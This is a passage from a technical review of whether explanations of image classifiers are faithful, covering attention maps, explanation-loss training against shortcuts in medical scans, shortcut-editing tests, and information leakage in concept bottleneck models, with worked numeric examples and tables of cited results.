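A gradient describes the network's response only while no ReLU switches on or off. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(x − 3), and attention lowers x from 5 to 1.5. The gradient at 5 is 1, so the predicted change is −3.5. But a ReLU cannot output less than 0, so the output falls from 2 to 0, a change of only −2.

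Only one ReLU follows a module in the last block of ResNet-18 before pooling and the linear layer, whereas six more blocks follow a module at the end of the first stage, and each can distort the effect further. The last columns of the table fit this explanation, since early attention switched far more of the later ReLUs. However, the share of switched ReLUs cannot fully explain how accurate the prediction was. SimAM switched fewer of them from the third stage than from the fourth, yet the prediction was worse for the third.

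Bypassing an attention module may add to the problem. CBAM's weights are always below 1, so without them the later layers receive larger values than they received in training. Deletion tests also give the network inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Early attention can have an effect even when the correlation is low. The most accurate ResNet-18 in the study had SimAM in its first stage, where the gradient failed to predict what attention would do.

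A map can also have a high correlation without being a faithful explanation, because the correlation measures how nearly linear the later layers are. It is therefore bound to be high close to the output. The prediction was exact for regions A and B, although the map pointed to the wrong one. It would also be exact for a map that gave both regions a weight of 0.5. The margin would fall from 5.2 to 2.6, as predicted, even though the map would be uniformly grey.

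The test also covers the whole module, including CBAM's channel weights, which no map shows. Testing the map itself would require removing regions in order of their attention weights. Jia and colleagues did not do this in their wafer-map audit, where they used Grad-CAM for the CBAM network.

### Removing what attention highlights

Pathology researchers have run this kind of test on displayed attention maps. Their networks compute features for many small patches of a microscope slide, average those features using attention weights, and classify the average, so attention is applied late in the network.

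*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tested 1,674 slides with tumours. Removing the patches with the most attention lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.104 on average, while removing the same number of random patches lowered it by 0.0006. The most-attended patches alone were enough to recover the full-slide prediction. This is good evidence that attention finds patches the network uses, although random selection is a weak baseline. *xMIL* (2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to such networks and reports that this method consistently beat earlier explanation methods in faithfulness tests on four sets of slides.

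Attention's lack of a sign also causes problems in practice. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) used sets of handwritten digits labelled by a known rule: class 1 if the set contained an 8, class 2 if it contained a 9, class 3 if it contained both, and class 0 otherwise. A 9 is therefore evidence against class 1. They computed features with a ResNet-18 and scored how well attention identified the relevant digits. Ordinary attention scored 86.8% at finding digits that supported the label, but the average score was only 53.1% when low attention also had to identify digits that counted against the label.

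To address this, they add a second attention map, which training pushes towards a different prediction while keeping it close to the first. With this map for the opposing evidence, the average score rose to 89.7%. These scores compare attention with the rule behind the labels, not with the network's own calculation, though a network that classified the sets almost perfectly must have used the digits somehow.

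### Do the maps help people?

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, assumed that attention maps are faithful and asked whether they help people understand a network. The five "attention" methods they tested were all post-hoc attribution methods, not attention weights inside the network: CAM, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME, which hides parts of an image and observes the output. They applied these methods to a plain VGG-16 that identified birds.

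They divided 180 people with no background in computer vision into nine groups. Five groups saw one of these kinds of map, three saw other explanations, and one saw only predictions. The other explanations were TCAV's concept scores, a list of the present and absent features that justify a prediction, and a description of how the image would have to change to produce a different prediction.

Participants then guessed which images the network would classify correctly, and the researchers counted how often they were right. Groups that saw maps did not differ significantly from the group without explanations, while groups that saw TCAV or the "how would it have to change" method did significantly better than those that saw maps. Akula and Zhu report these results only in words, so the size of the differences is unknown. In the satisfaction ratings, which ran from 0 to 9, the maps scored between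 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

In another test, participants compared the reliability of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on images that all three had classified correctly. Seeing the maps helped them no more than seeing the predictions alone. A similar study by Selvaraju and colleagues got a more favourable result, but it had no comparison group without maps.

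## Whether an explanation loss changes what the network uses or only its map

An explanation loss computed from an attribution map can fall because the network stops relying on the region that the loss penalises, or because the map changes while the network still relies on that region. Heo, Joo and Moon used a fooling loss to produce misleading maps on purpose. An engineer might do the same by accident, because changing the map is enough to lower the loss.

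### A flat slope on both sides of a step

The "right for the right reasons" penalty of Ross and colleagues keeps the gradient small at the marked pixels of the training images, but the output can still change a lot at inputs farther from those images.

In the hospital example, let s be the brightness of the scanner mark, which is 0 in images without the mark and 1 in images with it. Suppose the network computes the logit for "tumour" as

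z = 6 × h(s) − 3, where h(s) = ReLU(2s − 0.5) − ReLU(2s − 1.5)

| Brightness of the mark | Logit | Slope of the logit | Probability of a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |

No training image has a half-bright mark, so the slope is zero at every training image. The penalty is therefore zero for any value of λ, and a gradient map leaves the mark dark even though the mark alone decides the diagnosis. Occlusion would reveal the mark's role, and so would integrated gradients with a black baseline, which would attribute the whole difference of 6 between the two logits to the mark.

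*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a small network trained on points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was the shortcut. When the researchers penalised the slope of the network's output in the vertical direction, the class boundary ran straight up and down at each training point but curved elsewhere, so moving a point vertically could still change its class. The boundary straightened only when they also added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes the whole function smoother.

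They also prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, statistical models that are easier to analyse than neural networks. Even if the slope is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut changes the output by at least an amount that grows with the size of the change. That amount becomes small only if the function is very smooth overall, but smoothing also weakens the network's response to the features it should use.

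### Counting crosses and reading X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether better maps and less reliance on shortcuts go together. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with five versions whose training used a mask of the relevant part of each image:

- **Masked training** shuffles the pixels outside the mask and trains the network on the result.
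- **ActDiff** penalises the distance between the network's internal features for the full image and for the shuffled version.
- **Adversarial training** adds a second network that tries to tell the two versions apart from those features, and rewards the classifier for making this impossible.
- **GradMask** penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two logits.
- **The penalty of Ross and colleagues** does the same for the gradient of the summed log probabilities.

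Only GradMask and the Ross penalty include a map in the loss.

Each image in the synthetic task contained a small box and either one or two crosses, and the network had to tell how many crosses there were. In the 500 training images, the box was always at the bottom left if there was one cross and at the bottom right if there were two. The researchers swapped these positions in the validation and test images, so a network that relied on the box would get every answer wrong. They scored the networks by AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a random image of one class a higher score than a random image of the other. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the network always ranks the pair the wrong way round.

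The ordinary network quickly fell to an AUC of 0. ActDiff and adversarial training learned to count the crosses, though adversarial training was hard to get working. GradMask and the Ross penalty trained unstably and never reached the best scores, but they stopped the network from depending on the box. All four methods moved the maps away from the box, and across training runs, higher AUC correlated with better overlap between the map and the crosses. Masked training was an exception, since the network counted well while its maps still highlighted the box. Its training images never contained an intact box, so it could not learn to link one to a label.

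The relationship was much weaker on real X-rays. In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections. During training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and during testing 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the researchers had seen differences between the collections. The other task was to detect pneumonia, with radiologists' boxes as masks. The researchers linked the disease to the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and again reversed the link for the test.

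The table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the intersection over union between the mask and the brightest pixels of a plain gradient map.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
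| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, while masked training had the highest AUC but slightly lower overlap than the ordinary network. These AUC differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The differences are much larger on the pneumonia task, where ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell a little. GradMask had the best overlap, 0.17, but its network did no better than guessing. An ordinary network trained without the link between disease and direction had the same overlap and an AUC of 0.76, so the overlap scores alone could not show which of these two networks worked.

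GradMask's pneumonia maps could still have been accurate. The direction of an X-ray affects the entire image, including the lungs, so a network could pick up the shortcut while looking only inside the boxes. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are not guaranteed to remove the influence of a shortcut inside the mask. They also note that their samples were small and the shifts large. The AUC gains are probably overstated, because they chose each method's settings using validation images in which the link was already reversed. A hospital that did not know about the shortcut would not have such images.

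### Consistent maps of brain tumours

The brain-tumour study by Akter and colleagues used an explanation loss that needs no masks. It flips or crops an image and computes a Grad-CAM map of the result. This map should resemble the equally flipped or cropped map of the original image more than it resembles the maps of other images. For image i, the loss is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(simᵢᵢ / 0.5) / Σⱼ exp(simᵢⱼ / 0.5) ]

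where simᵢⱼ is the similarity between the transformed map of image i and the map computed from the transformed version of image j. With two images and similarities of 0.9 for the matching map and 0.4 for the other, the loss is 0.31. The researchers added it to the classification loss with a weight of 0.25. Nothing in it mentions the tumour, and a map that consistently marked a shortcut could satisfy it too.

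| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour (higher is better) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Region removal divides the image into 70 pieces and removes them whole, in order of their average score on the map. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between the five patient groups used to test the networks, so they do not seem to show a clear change in faithfulness.

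The results for single tumour types are even harder to reconcile. For meningiomas, the consistency loss improved deletion from 0.69 to 0.41 but worsened insertion from 0.96 to 0.90. Pituitary tumours had the worst localisation of the three types, yet the ordinary network's maps for them scored best on deletion (0.07) and region removal (0.91). Those maps may have correctly identified evidence outside the tumour. But insertion was only 0.43, so it is also possible that the network rarely predicts a pituitary tumour for a damaged image, whichever pieces are missing.

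Akter and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so they cannot say how much the scores would vary between training runs. They used one network design, one kind of map and one dataset, and that dataset is known to reveal the diagnosis without the tumour. Their random crops could be as small as 8% of the image and may have excluded the tumour. They also did not measure whether the maps became more consistent, which was what the loss was meant to achieve.

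### Guidance from marked regions

Training with radiologists' boxes can improve localisation far more than a consistency loss does. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained networks to detect 14 abnormalities in 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. One X-ray can show several abnormalities, so the loss compares the Grad-CAM map for each abnormality only with the boxes for that abnormality. It keeps the map cells at least half as bright as the brightest one and penalises the share of their brightness that falls outside the boxes.

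For EfficientNet-B1, a CNN, the share of the map inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, while the F1 score over all predictions barely changed, from 0.690 to 0.692. Most of the improvement came at the lowest weight the researchers tried, 0.1, which raised the share to 0.553. Three transformers also produced much better-placed maps, with small gains or losses in F1.

These results are consistent with a network that learned to use the abnormality, but equally consistent with one that changed only its map. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut would have helped equally on both. Faruqui and Dubey also trained each version only once and scored the networks on almost the same quantity that the loss had trained them to improve. They do not treat the better overlap as direct evidence of faithfulness.

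Their earlier paper, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, was less careful and called overlap with the boxes "spatial faithfulness". It compared 224 DenseNet-121 networks trained on seven abnormalities with different losses and loss weights. A higher weight on the explanation loss put more of the map's total brightness inside the boxes. But it also left more boxes with no highlighted area and put a smaller share of the brightest half of the map inside a box. The choice of loss changed the maps a lot but had very little effect on accuracy.

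Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, did not include the attribution map in the loss. They added a gate that gives each cell of the last feature maps a weight between 0 and 1, and trained these weights to match a box around the object. The network classifies the image from the weighted features, but they compute Grad-CAM from the features before weighting. On bird photographs, a score for how well the map locates the bird rose from 0.584 to 0.715, and accuracy stayed at about 75%. Training the map directly raised the score further, to 0.769, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

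Their control experiments show that most of the gain came from changes in the encoder's features and depended on the boxes being in the right place. The score was 0.683 when the gate still learned from the boxes but the classifier ignored it. It was only 0.597 when they froze the encoder and trained just the gate and the final layer, and 0.619 when they used boxes from other images. The maps also improved on two sets of chest X-rays. In one pneumonia image, which they picked because its improvement was the median, the share of the map inside the radiologists' box rose from 0.23 to 0.40.

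This is better evidence that the network itself changed than a map that the loss optimised directly would be. But it doesn't establish that the network relies more on the bird or the lesion, because a feature at the bird's position can contain information about the branch the bird sits on.

Some researchers report gains in faithfulness. *CAMAL* (2026) trains attention to match the outlines of relevant regions, and finds that the attention becomes both more faithful and better aligned with them. The gains on the main task were smaller and depended on the setting.

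### Better deletion scores without an explanation loss

A faithfulness score can also improve even when the training loss has no explanation term. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with a contrastive one, which pulls the internal features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. They tried both the supervised contrastive loss, which compares each image with all the others in a batch, and the triplet loss, which compares each image with one of the same class and one of another. They then froze the encoder, fitted a linear classifier to its features and computed Grad-CAM maps for that classifier.

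They measured faithfulness by pixel flipping, a form of the deletion test in which lower is again better. These are averages over five training runs:

| | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 95.3% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel flipping | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy | 89.2% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| 50 ImageNet classes, pixel flipping | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
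| 50 ImageNet classes, pointing game | 84% | 85% | 67% |

The supervised contrastive loss improved pixel-flipping scores on both image collections but hardly changed pointing-game scores. This is nearly the opposite of the brain-tumour result, where localisation improved and deletion did not. On ImageNet, adding a little noise to the image also changed the maps less. But the maps for different classes became more alike, which makes them less useful for explaining why the network chose one class over another.

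Arrighi and colleagues point out that the maps may not be more faithful. Contrastive networks tend to cope better with unfamiliar images, so pixel flipping may simply measure their maps more reliably. The contrastive networks were also trained on images with altered colours and, for ImageNet, blurring, while the cross-entropy networks were trained with only crops and flips. That difference alone might have changed how they respond to damaged images. Since even the classification loss can shift a deletion score this much, a better score after adding an explanation loss is weak evidence that the added loss made the network rely on the right region.

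### The defenders' reply

Defenders of explanation losses answer that whether a loss changes what the network uses depends on which map the loss uses. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* describes ISNet, a classifier trained to have little relevance in the background of its layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps. LRP passes the output score back through the layers. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) argues that if little relevance flows back to the background, the background can have little influence on the output. It reports that the trained networks ignore the background and work on data outside the training distribution.

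In preliminary experiments for ISNet, versions of LRP that leave out negative evidence failed to make the network resistant to misleading backgrounds. So did a version that lacks the mathematical justification of ISNet's own LRP rule, which is based on approximating each neuron by a linear formula. Training was also less stable when the gradient multiplied by the input was used instead of LRP.

The failures are evidence that the choice of map matters. The theoretical argument is less secure, because a linear approximation describes the network only near one image. In the step example, the version of LRP that ISNet uses would give a fully bright mark a relevance close to zero, if the constant that stabilises its divisions is small. The contributions through the two ReLUs are equal and opposite, so they cancel. ISNet's performance on unfamiliar data is therefore better evidence for the method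 than the theoretical argument is.

Defenders can also cite the original experiment by Ross and colleagues. The penalty restored accuracy on digits that no longer matched their grey squares, which it could not have done if it had changed only the network's map.

### Changing the shortcut

The most direct way to test whether a particular network uses a suspected shortcut is to edit the shortcut. In the hospital example, engineers could erase the mark from scans that have it, add it to scans that don't, and count how often the diagnosis changes. If joint training has worked, the count should be much lower than for the ordinary network. This test is more reliable than a deletion test because scans with and without the mark both occur in practice and the edited images look normal. Adebayo and colleagues used such a count to confirm that their networks relied on the planted cues.

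Heo, Piratla and colleagues ran tests of this kind on three image collections. In a harder version of the digit task, half of each image was a coloured decoy that revealed the label in training but indicated a wrong digit in the test. In photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, the shortcut was the background, which they replaced with a uniform colour for the test. In the third collection, of skin lesions, a coloured patch appeared in about half of the harmless cases but none of the cancers. The researchers could compare lesions with and without the patch.

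They also tried using the annotators' masks without penalising the gradient in the marked region. During training, they searched for the change to that region that would most increase the classification loss, applied it, and trained the network to give the right answer anyway. The table shows accuracy on the group of images where it was lowest.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
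| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes to the marked region | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The gradient penalty changed the networks' behaviour in all three cases, but changing the region itself worked better each time. On the digits, combining the two methods worked much better than using either alone. The gradients help explain why. With the penalty, the gradient at the decoy was tiny but still about 26% as large as the gradient at the digit, so the penalty had weakened the response to both. A related method that trains against a range of changes at once left much larger gradients at the decoy, but they were only 5% as large as those at the digit.

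In the skin-lesion experiment, the penalty may simply have made the network more likely to call any lesion harmless. Accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Such a shift would produce this pattern whether or not the network still used the patch.

In November 2026, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, published the most direct comparison so far. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs, and the network had to identify the garment. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the test images. They trained a ResNet-18 and a transformer with four different additions to the loss:

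- **Sufficiency** also trains the network on images that show only the garment, on a plain background.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to give every class the same probability when the garment is covered.
- **Invariance** penalises the share of the gradient map that falls outside the garment.
- **Alignment** rewards a gradient map that resembles the garment's outline.

The invariance and alignment losses act on the map, while the sufficiency and uncertainty losses change the network's input images. The first two increased the share of the map inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. The sufficiency loss raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less.

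The researchers then showed the ResNet-18 images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut. Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift towards the garment, mainly when the shortcut was a square or a strongly linked background. The map losses had smaller, less consistent effects, and they improved gradient maps much more than occlusion maps. Occlusion maps measure actual changes in the output, so this suggests that the losses affected the gradients more than the network's behaviour.

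A deletion-style score could not have replaced these tests. When the square matched the garment in 95% of the training images, a ResNet-18 trained with all four additions relied less on the square, was more accurate on images with random shortcuts, and had maps that moved towards the garment. But its faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think its maps moved further towards the garment than its behaviour did. The ordinary network could score well because it used the square and its maps marked it.

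The results probably overstate how much all four additions help, because each λ was chosen by accuracy on the images with a random shortcut. The images are also much simpler than medical scans. Sufficiency helped less with the tint, because the tint also covers the garment and remains when the background is removed. The scanner signature in *SpurBreast* poses the same problem.

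## Whether a jointly trained explanation is the reason for the decision

Some jointly trained networks output a reason along with the diagnosis, such as "spiculated margin" (a spiky edge) for "cancer". The reason can be true of the patient but play no part in how the network reached the diagnosis. How likely this is depends largely on whether the network predicts the two in parallel or predicts the diagnosis from the reason.

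### Two heads on one encoder

Suppose a shared encoder turns a mammogram into two numbers, (2, 1). The attribute head uses only the first number and predicts a spiculated margin because it is positive. The decision head uses only the second number and predicts cancer. Both predictions may be correct, but changing the first number to −2 would remove the stated reason without changing the diagnosis. Training does not discourage this, because each head is trained to match its own labels and neither loss compares the two outputs.

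Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability* that learning the decision and explanation tasks in parallel may decouple decisions from explanations. Their payment-fraud detection network therefore uses its predicted reasons as the input to its decision layer.

Frequent agreement between the two heads is weak evidence that they are connected. If 50 of 100 breast masses are malignant, and 40 of the malignant masses and 10 of the benign ones have a spiculated margin, then a perfect cancer detector and a perfect margin detector would agree on 80 of the 100. They would agree this often even if they were separate networks with no shared weights, because spiculated margins are more common in the malignant masses.

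The same problem arises when a heatmap for the diagnosis falls inside the lesion outline that the network has drawn. If the outline is accurate and the heatmap is centred on the lesion, they have to overlap, even if the diagnosis head uses features that the outline head does not use. Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the features used for the outline requires changing those features and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

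### Correcting the reason and watching the diagnosis

Shimaya (2026), in *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task*, made a change of this kind, although the goal was to help radiologists rather than to test explanations. The network, a CNN, finds masses in an image and gives each one a malignancy score, while parallel heads predict findings such as the type of margin. After training, the method works as follows:

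1. The network computes features f for a mass, and from them a malignancy score and a finding.
2. A radiologist supplies the correct finding.
3. The software computes the gradient of the finding's loss with respect to f. The weights of the network stay fixed.
4. It moves the features a step in the direction that lowers this loss, and the malignancy head scores the new features.

As a formula, with B for the malignancy head and α for the size of the step,

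new score = B(f − α × ∂L_finding/∂f)

In the example with features (2, 1), this gradient is zero for the second number, so no correction to the margin could change the diagnosis. If the decision head instead added the two numbers, its score would be 3, and a correction that lowered the first number from 2 to −1 would reduce the score to 0. How much the diagnosis changes therefore indicates how far the two heads depend on the same features.

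Shimaya simulated the radiologist by feeding in the correct labels from the dataset, or random labels as a control. The table gives average precision for finding malignant masses in 361 test mammograms, where higher is better. "Assessment" is a radiologist's overall rating of how suspicious the mass looks. The last two columns are for a different architecture, in which the malignancy head receives the predicted finding as well as the image features, and the correction replaces that prediction.

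| Finding corrected | Parallel heads, before | Correct label carried back | Random label carried back | Finding fed to decision, before | Finding replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 59.2 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Margin | 63.2 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Distortion | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| Assessment | 62.4 | 69.8 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 68.9 |
| Margin, distortion and assessment | 64.6 | 73.4 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 67.7 |

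The margin results suggest that the two heads share some features. Correct labels helped and random ones did not, so the improvement was not just a side effect of disturbing the features. With one false alarm allowed per ten images, the share of malignant masses found rose from 50.7% to 58.2%. Correcting the shape did not improve average precision. Shimaya attributes this to a weak link between shape and malignancy in mammograms.

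The large gains from correcting the assessment are weaker evidence about the network's reasons. A radiologist's rating of suspicion is close to being the diagnosis, so correcting it nearly gives the network the answer. The tests on lung CT, where correcting a finding raised average precision by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, have a similar problem. No biopsies were available, so the "correct" diagnosis was the average suspicion rating of the same radiologists who had labelled the findings.

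Perhaps the most informative results are in the last two columns. Replacing the predicted margin with the correct one left average precision unchanged, even though the margin is an input to the decision in that wiring and would appear from a diagram of the network to be a reason for the diagnosis. Shimaya attributes this to the image features, which stay the same and dominate the malignancy head's input. EAT, the attribute system described earlier, has a similar bypass.

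Even a clear response would not show which way the dependence runs. Changing the shared features changes both outputs, as one would expect if a single "spiky edge" feature fed both heads. That is the best case for parallel heads, because the stated reason then names something the diagnosis used. But the extent to which this holds must be measured for each finding. Carrying a correction back to the shared features can also make the diagnosis worse. In one benign mass, a true finding that usually points to cancer raised the malignancy score.

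### Shared parts inside the network

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, the work on self-explaining transformers mentioned earlier, examined whether separate parts of the network compute the class scores and the patch scores. If so, the two would have little connection to each other.

Each layer of a transformer contains several parallel attention modules. The researchers estimated how much setting each module's output to zero would change the classification loss and the explanation loss, and correlated the two sets of estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the modules that matter most for classifying also matter most for explaining.

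Across ten image collections, the correlation averaged 0.49 for a smaller transformer and 0.90 for a larger one. It was at least 0.90 in each of the first six layers of the smaller transformer but fell to 0.43 in the last. So the two outputs share most of their early processing and diverge towards the end.

This is limited reassurance, because learning to explain had not brought the two calculations closer together. Networks trained only to classify had correlations of 0.54 and 0.90, not statistically different from those of the self-explaining networks. The larger self-explaining network had also learned to imitate Grad-CAM maps, which come from the gradients of the class score, and the paper notes that this may have raised its overlap. In addition, a module outputs many numbers, so two calculations could both need the module while using different numbers from it, as the heads do in the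 (2, 1) example.

Another experiment in the paper shows that the explanation can change with little effect on the classification. The researchers took the difference in weights between a network trained to explain and one trained only to classify, and added it to a classifier for a different kind of image. The explanations improved a great deal. Adding only the difference for the last six layers gave 84% of the improvement in rank correlation with the target maps, while average accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. An explanation that can improve this much with so little effect on accuracy is produced alongside the decision. It may be accurate, and the paper says its tests of faithfulness support this, but the network's architecture does not guarantee it.

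### Sending the decision through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, the first part, g, computes concept scores from the image, and the second part, f, receives only those scores. This removes the parallel path, so the decision has to depend on the scores. However, a score may not measure the concept it is named after.

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent training** fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concept values, so f never sees the scores that g produces until the network is in use.
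- **Sequential training** fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- **Joint training** fits both at once, with the weighted loss given earlier.

Only joint training lets the decision loss change the concept scores. This can make the decision more accurate, but it also rewards g for encoding in a score any information that helps the decision, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

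Users can test the connection with an intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept with its true value, as in the knee X-ray experiment by Koh and colleagues. How much a correction helps depends partly on what else it changes. In a basic bottleneck, correcting "black crown" on a bird leaves the score for "black throat" alone, although birds with one often have the other. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* links them through hidden groups of images with similar concepts. Suppose there are two equally likely groups. In one, each of the two black features has a probability of 0.9, and in the other 0.1. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.5. Once a user confirms the black crown, the first group has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, so the probability of a black throat becomes

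0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

On photographs of 200 bird species, five corrections raised this network's accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a basic bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts. The gain is useful to someone making corrections, but the corrections are harder to interpret as a test of the network's reasons, because the effect of correcting the crown now includes everything the crown implies about other features.

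These bird results probably overstate how well interventions work in general. As with EAT's attributes, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a "true" concept can give the network information about the species even if the feature is hidden in the photograph.

When f is linear, the last step of a bottleneck has an exact explanation. The score for a species is a constant plus a weighted sum of concept values, so each concept's contribution can be calculated directly, much as HiResCAM calculates the contribution of each cell in a suitable CNN. For a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak, the largest contributions in the latent-class network came from the belly and breast *not* being a solid colour, which a heatmap could not have expressed.

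### What leaks through a concept score

Leakage is information that a concept score carries beyond the concept itself. The usual definition relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's score for it and Y the correct decision, then, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets it out, the score leaks information about the task when

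I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A score can also leak information about another concept, if it reveals more about that concept than the true value would.

Here is an extreme case. Suppose bone spurs are unrelated to a certain disease, and that four kinds of X-ray are equally common:

| Bone spurs | Disease | Score for "bone spurs" |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

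If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the concept prediction is always correct. Whether a patient has spurs gives no information about the disease, so I(C; Y) is 0. But the exact score reveals the disease, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit, the maximum. A flexible decision layer could learn to read the disease from the exact score. The network would then be perfectly accurate on both the concept and the diagnosis, but its stated reason for the diagnosis would be false.

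For a patient with the disease but no spurs, the network gives spurs a score of 0.2 and diagnoses the disease correctly. If a doctor intervenes and replaces the score with the true value, 0, the network will probably switch to the wrong diagnosis, "no disease", because 0 is closer to 0.1 than to 0.2.

Two papers from 2021 established that something like this happens in trained networks. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, that when concepts are continuous scores instead of yes-or-no values, the decision layer can use information about other concepts or the task. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* compared the three ways of training. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that it found independent training came closest to how a bottleneck is supposed to work, while sequential and joint training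 tended to put extra information about the image into the scores.

The same 2021 paper computed saliency maps for the concepts and found that, however the network was trained, the concepts often did not seem to depend on the relevant part of the image. For instance, a network that has learned to recognize a species might predict "yellow throat" from the bird's overall shape. Saliency maps are uncertain evidence, for the reasons given earlier. Independent training stops the decision layer from learning to read hidden codes, but this problem would lie in the concept predictor, which could still predict the throat's color without using that part of the image.

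### Attempts to stop it

Galliamov and colleagues added a penalty on I(X; C), the information that the concept scores C carry about the image X, while rewarding information about the label. They tested it on six kinds of concept bottleneck. In the jointly trained one with continuous scores, accuracy on bird species rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and a leakage score for individual concepts fell from 4.69 to 2.01. Average accuracy over a series of corrections to the concepts also rose, from about 54% to 66%.

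The penalty improved leakage scores, but it is less clear that it did so for the intended reason. The penalty is meant to reduce the information a bottleneck keeps about the image, yet the researchers estimated that ordinary bottlenecks sometimes kept less than penalised ones. They suggest that ordinary bottlenecks discard useful information indiscriminately, which may be true. Tests of six penalty strengths were also inconclusive.

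The same study shows how much leakage depends on the choice of concepts. Removing the half of the concepts that best predicted the species raised the ordinary network's leakage score from 4.69 to 16.29, and the penalty only brought it down to 13.26. If the named concepts are not enough for the task, training pushes the missing information into them.

Another remedy is to give the decision layer yes-or-no concepts, so that it cannot use the difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.2. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does this and reports that its network does not leak. However, the network averages its decision over many sampled sets of concepts, so the final probability still depends on how likely each concept is. This leaves a little room for a hidden code, though far less than a flexible layer that uses the scores directly. Yes-or-no values can also carry extra information themselves,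 for example if a network's wrong "no spurs" answers occur mostly for patients with the disease.

### The case for leaking on purpose

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are almost never complete, and a network restricted to them will be inaccurate. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A "hybrid" network, whose decision layer also received 500 unnamed numbers computed from the image, identified 73.3%.

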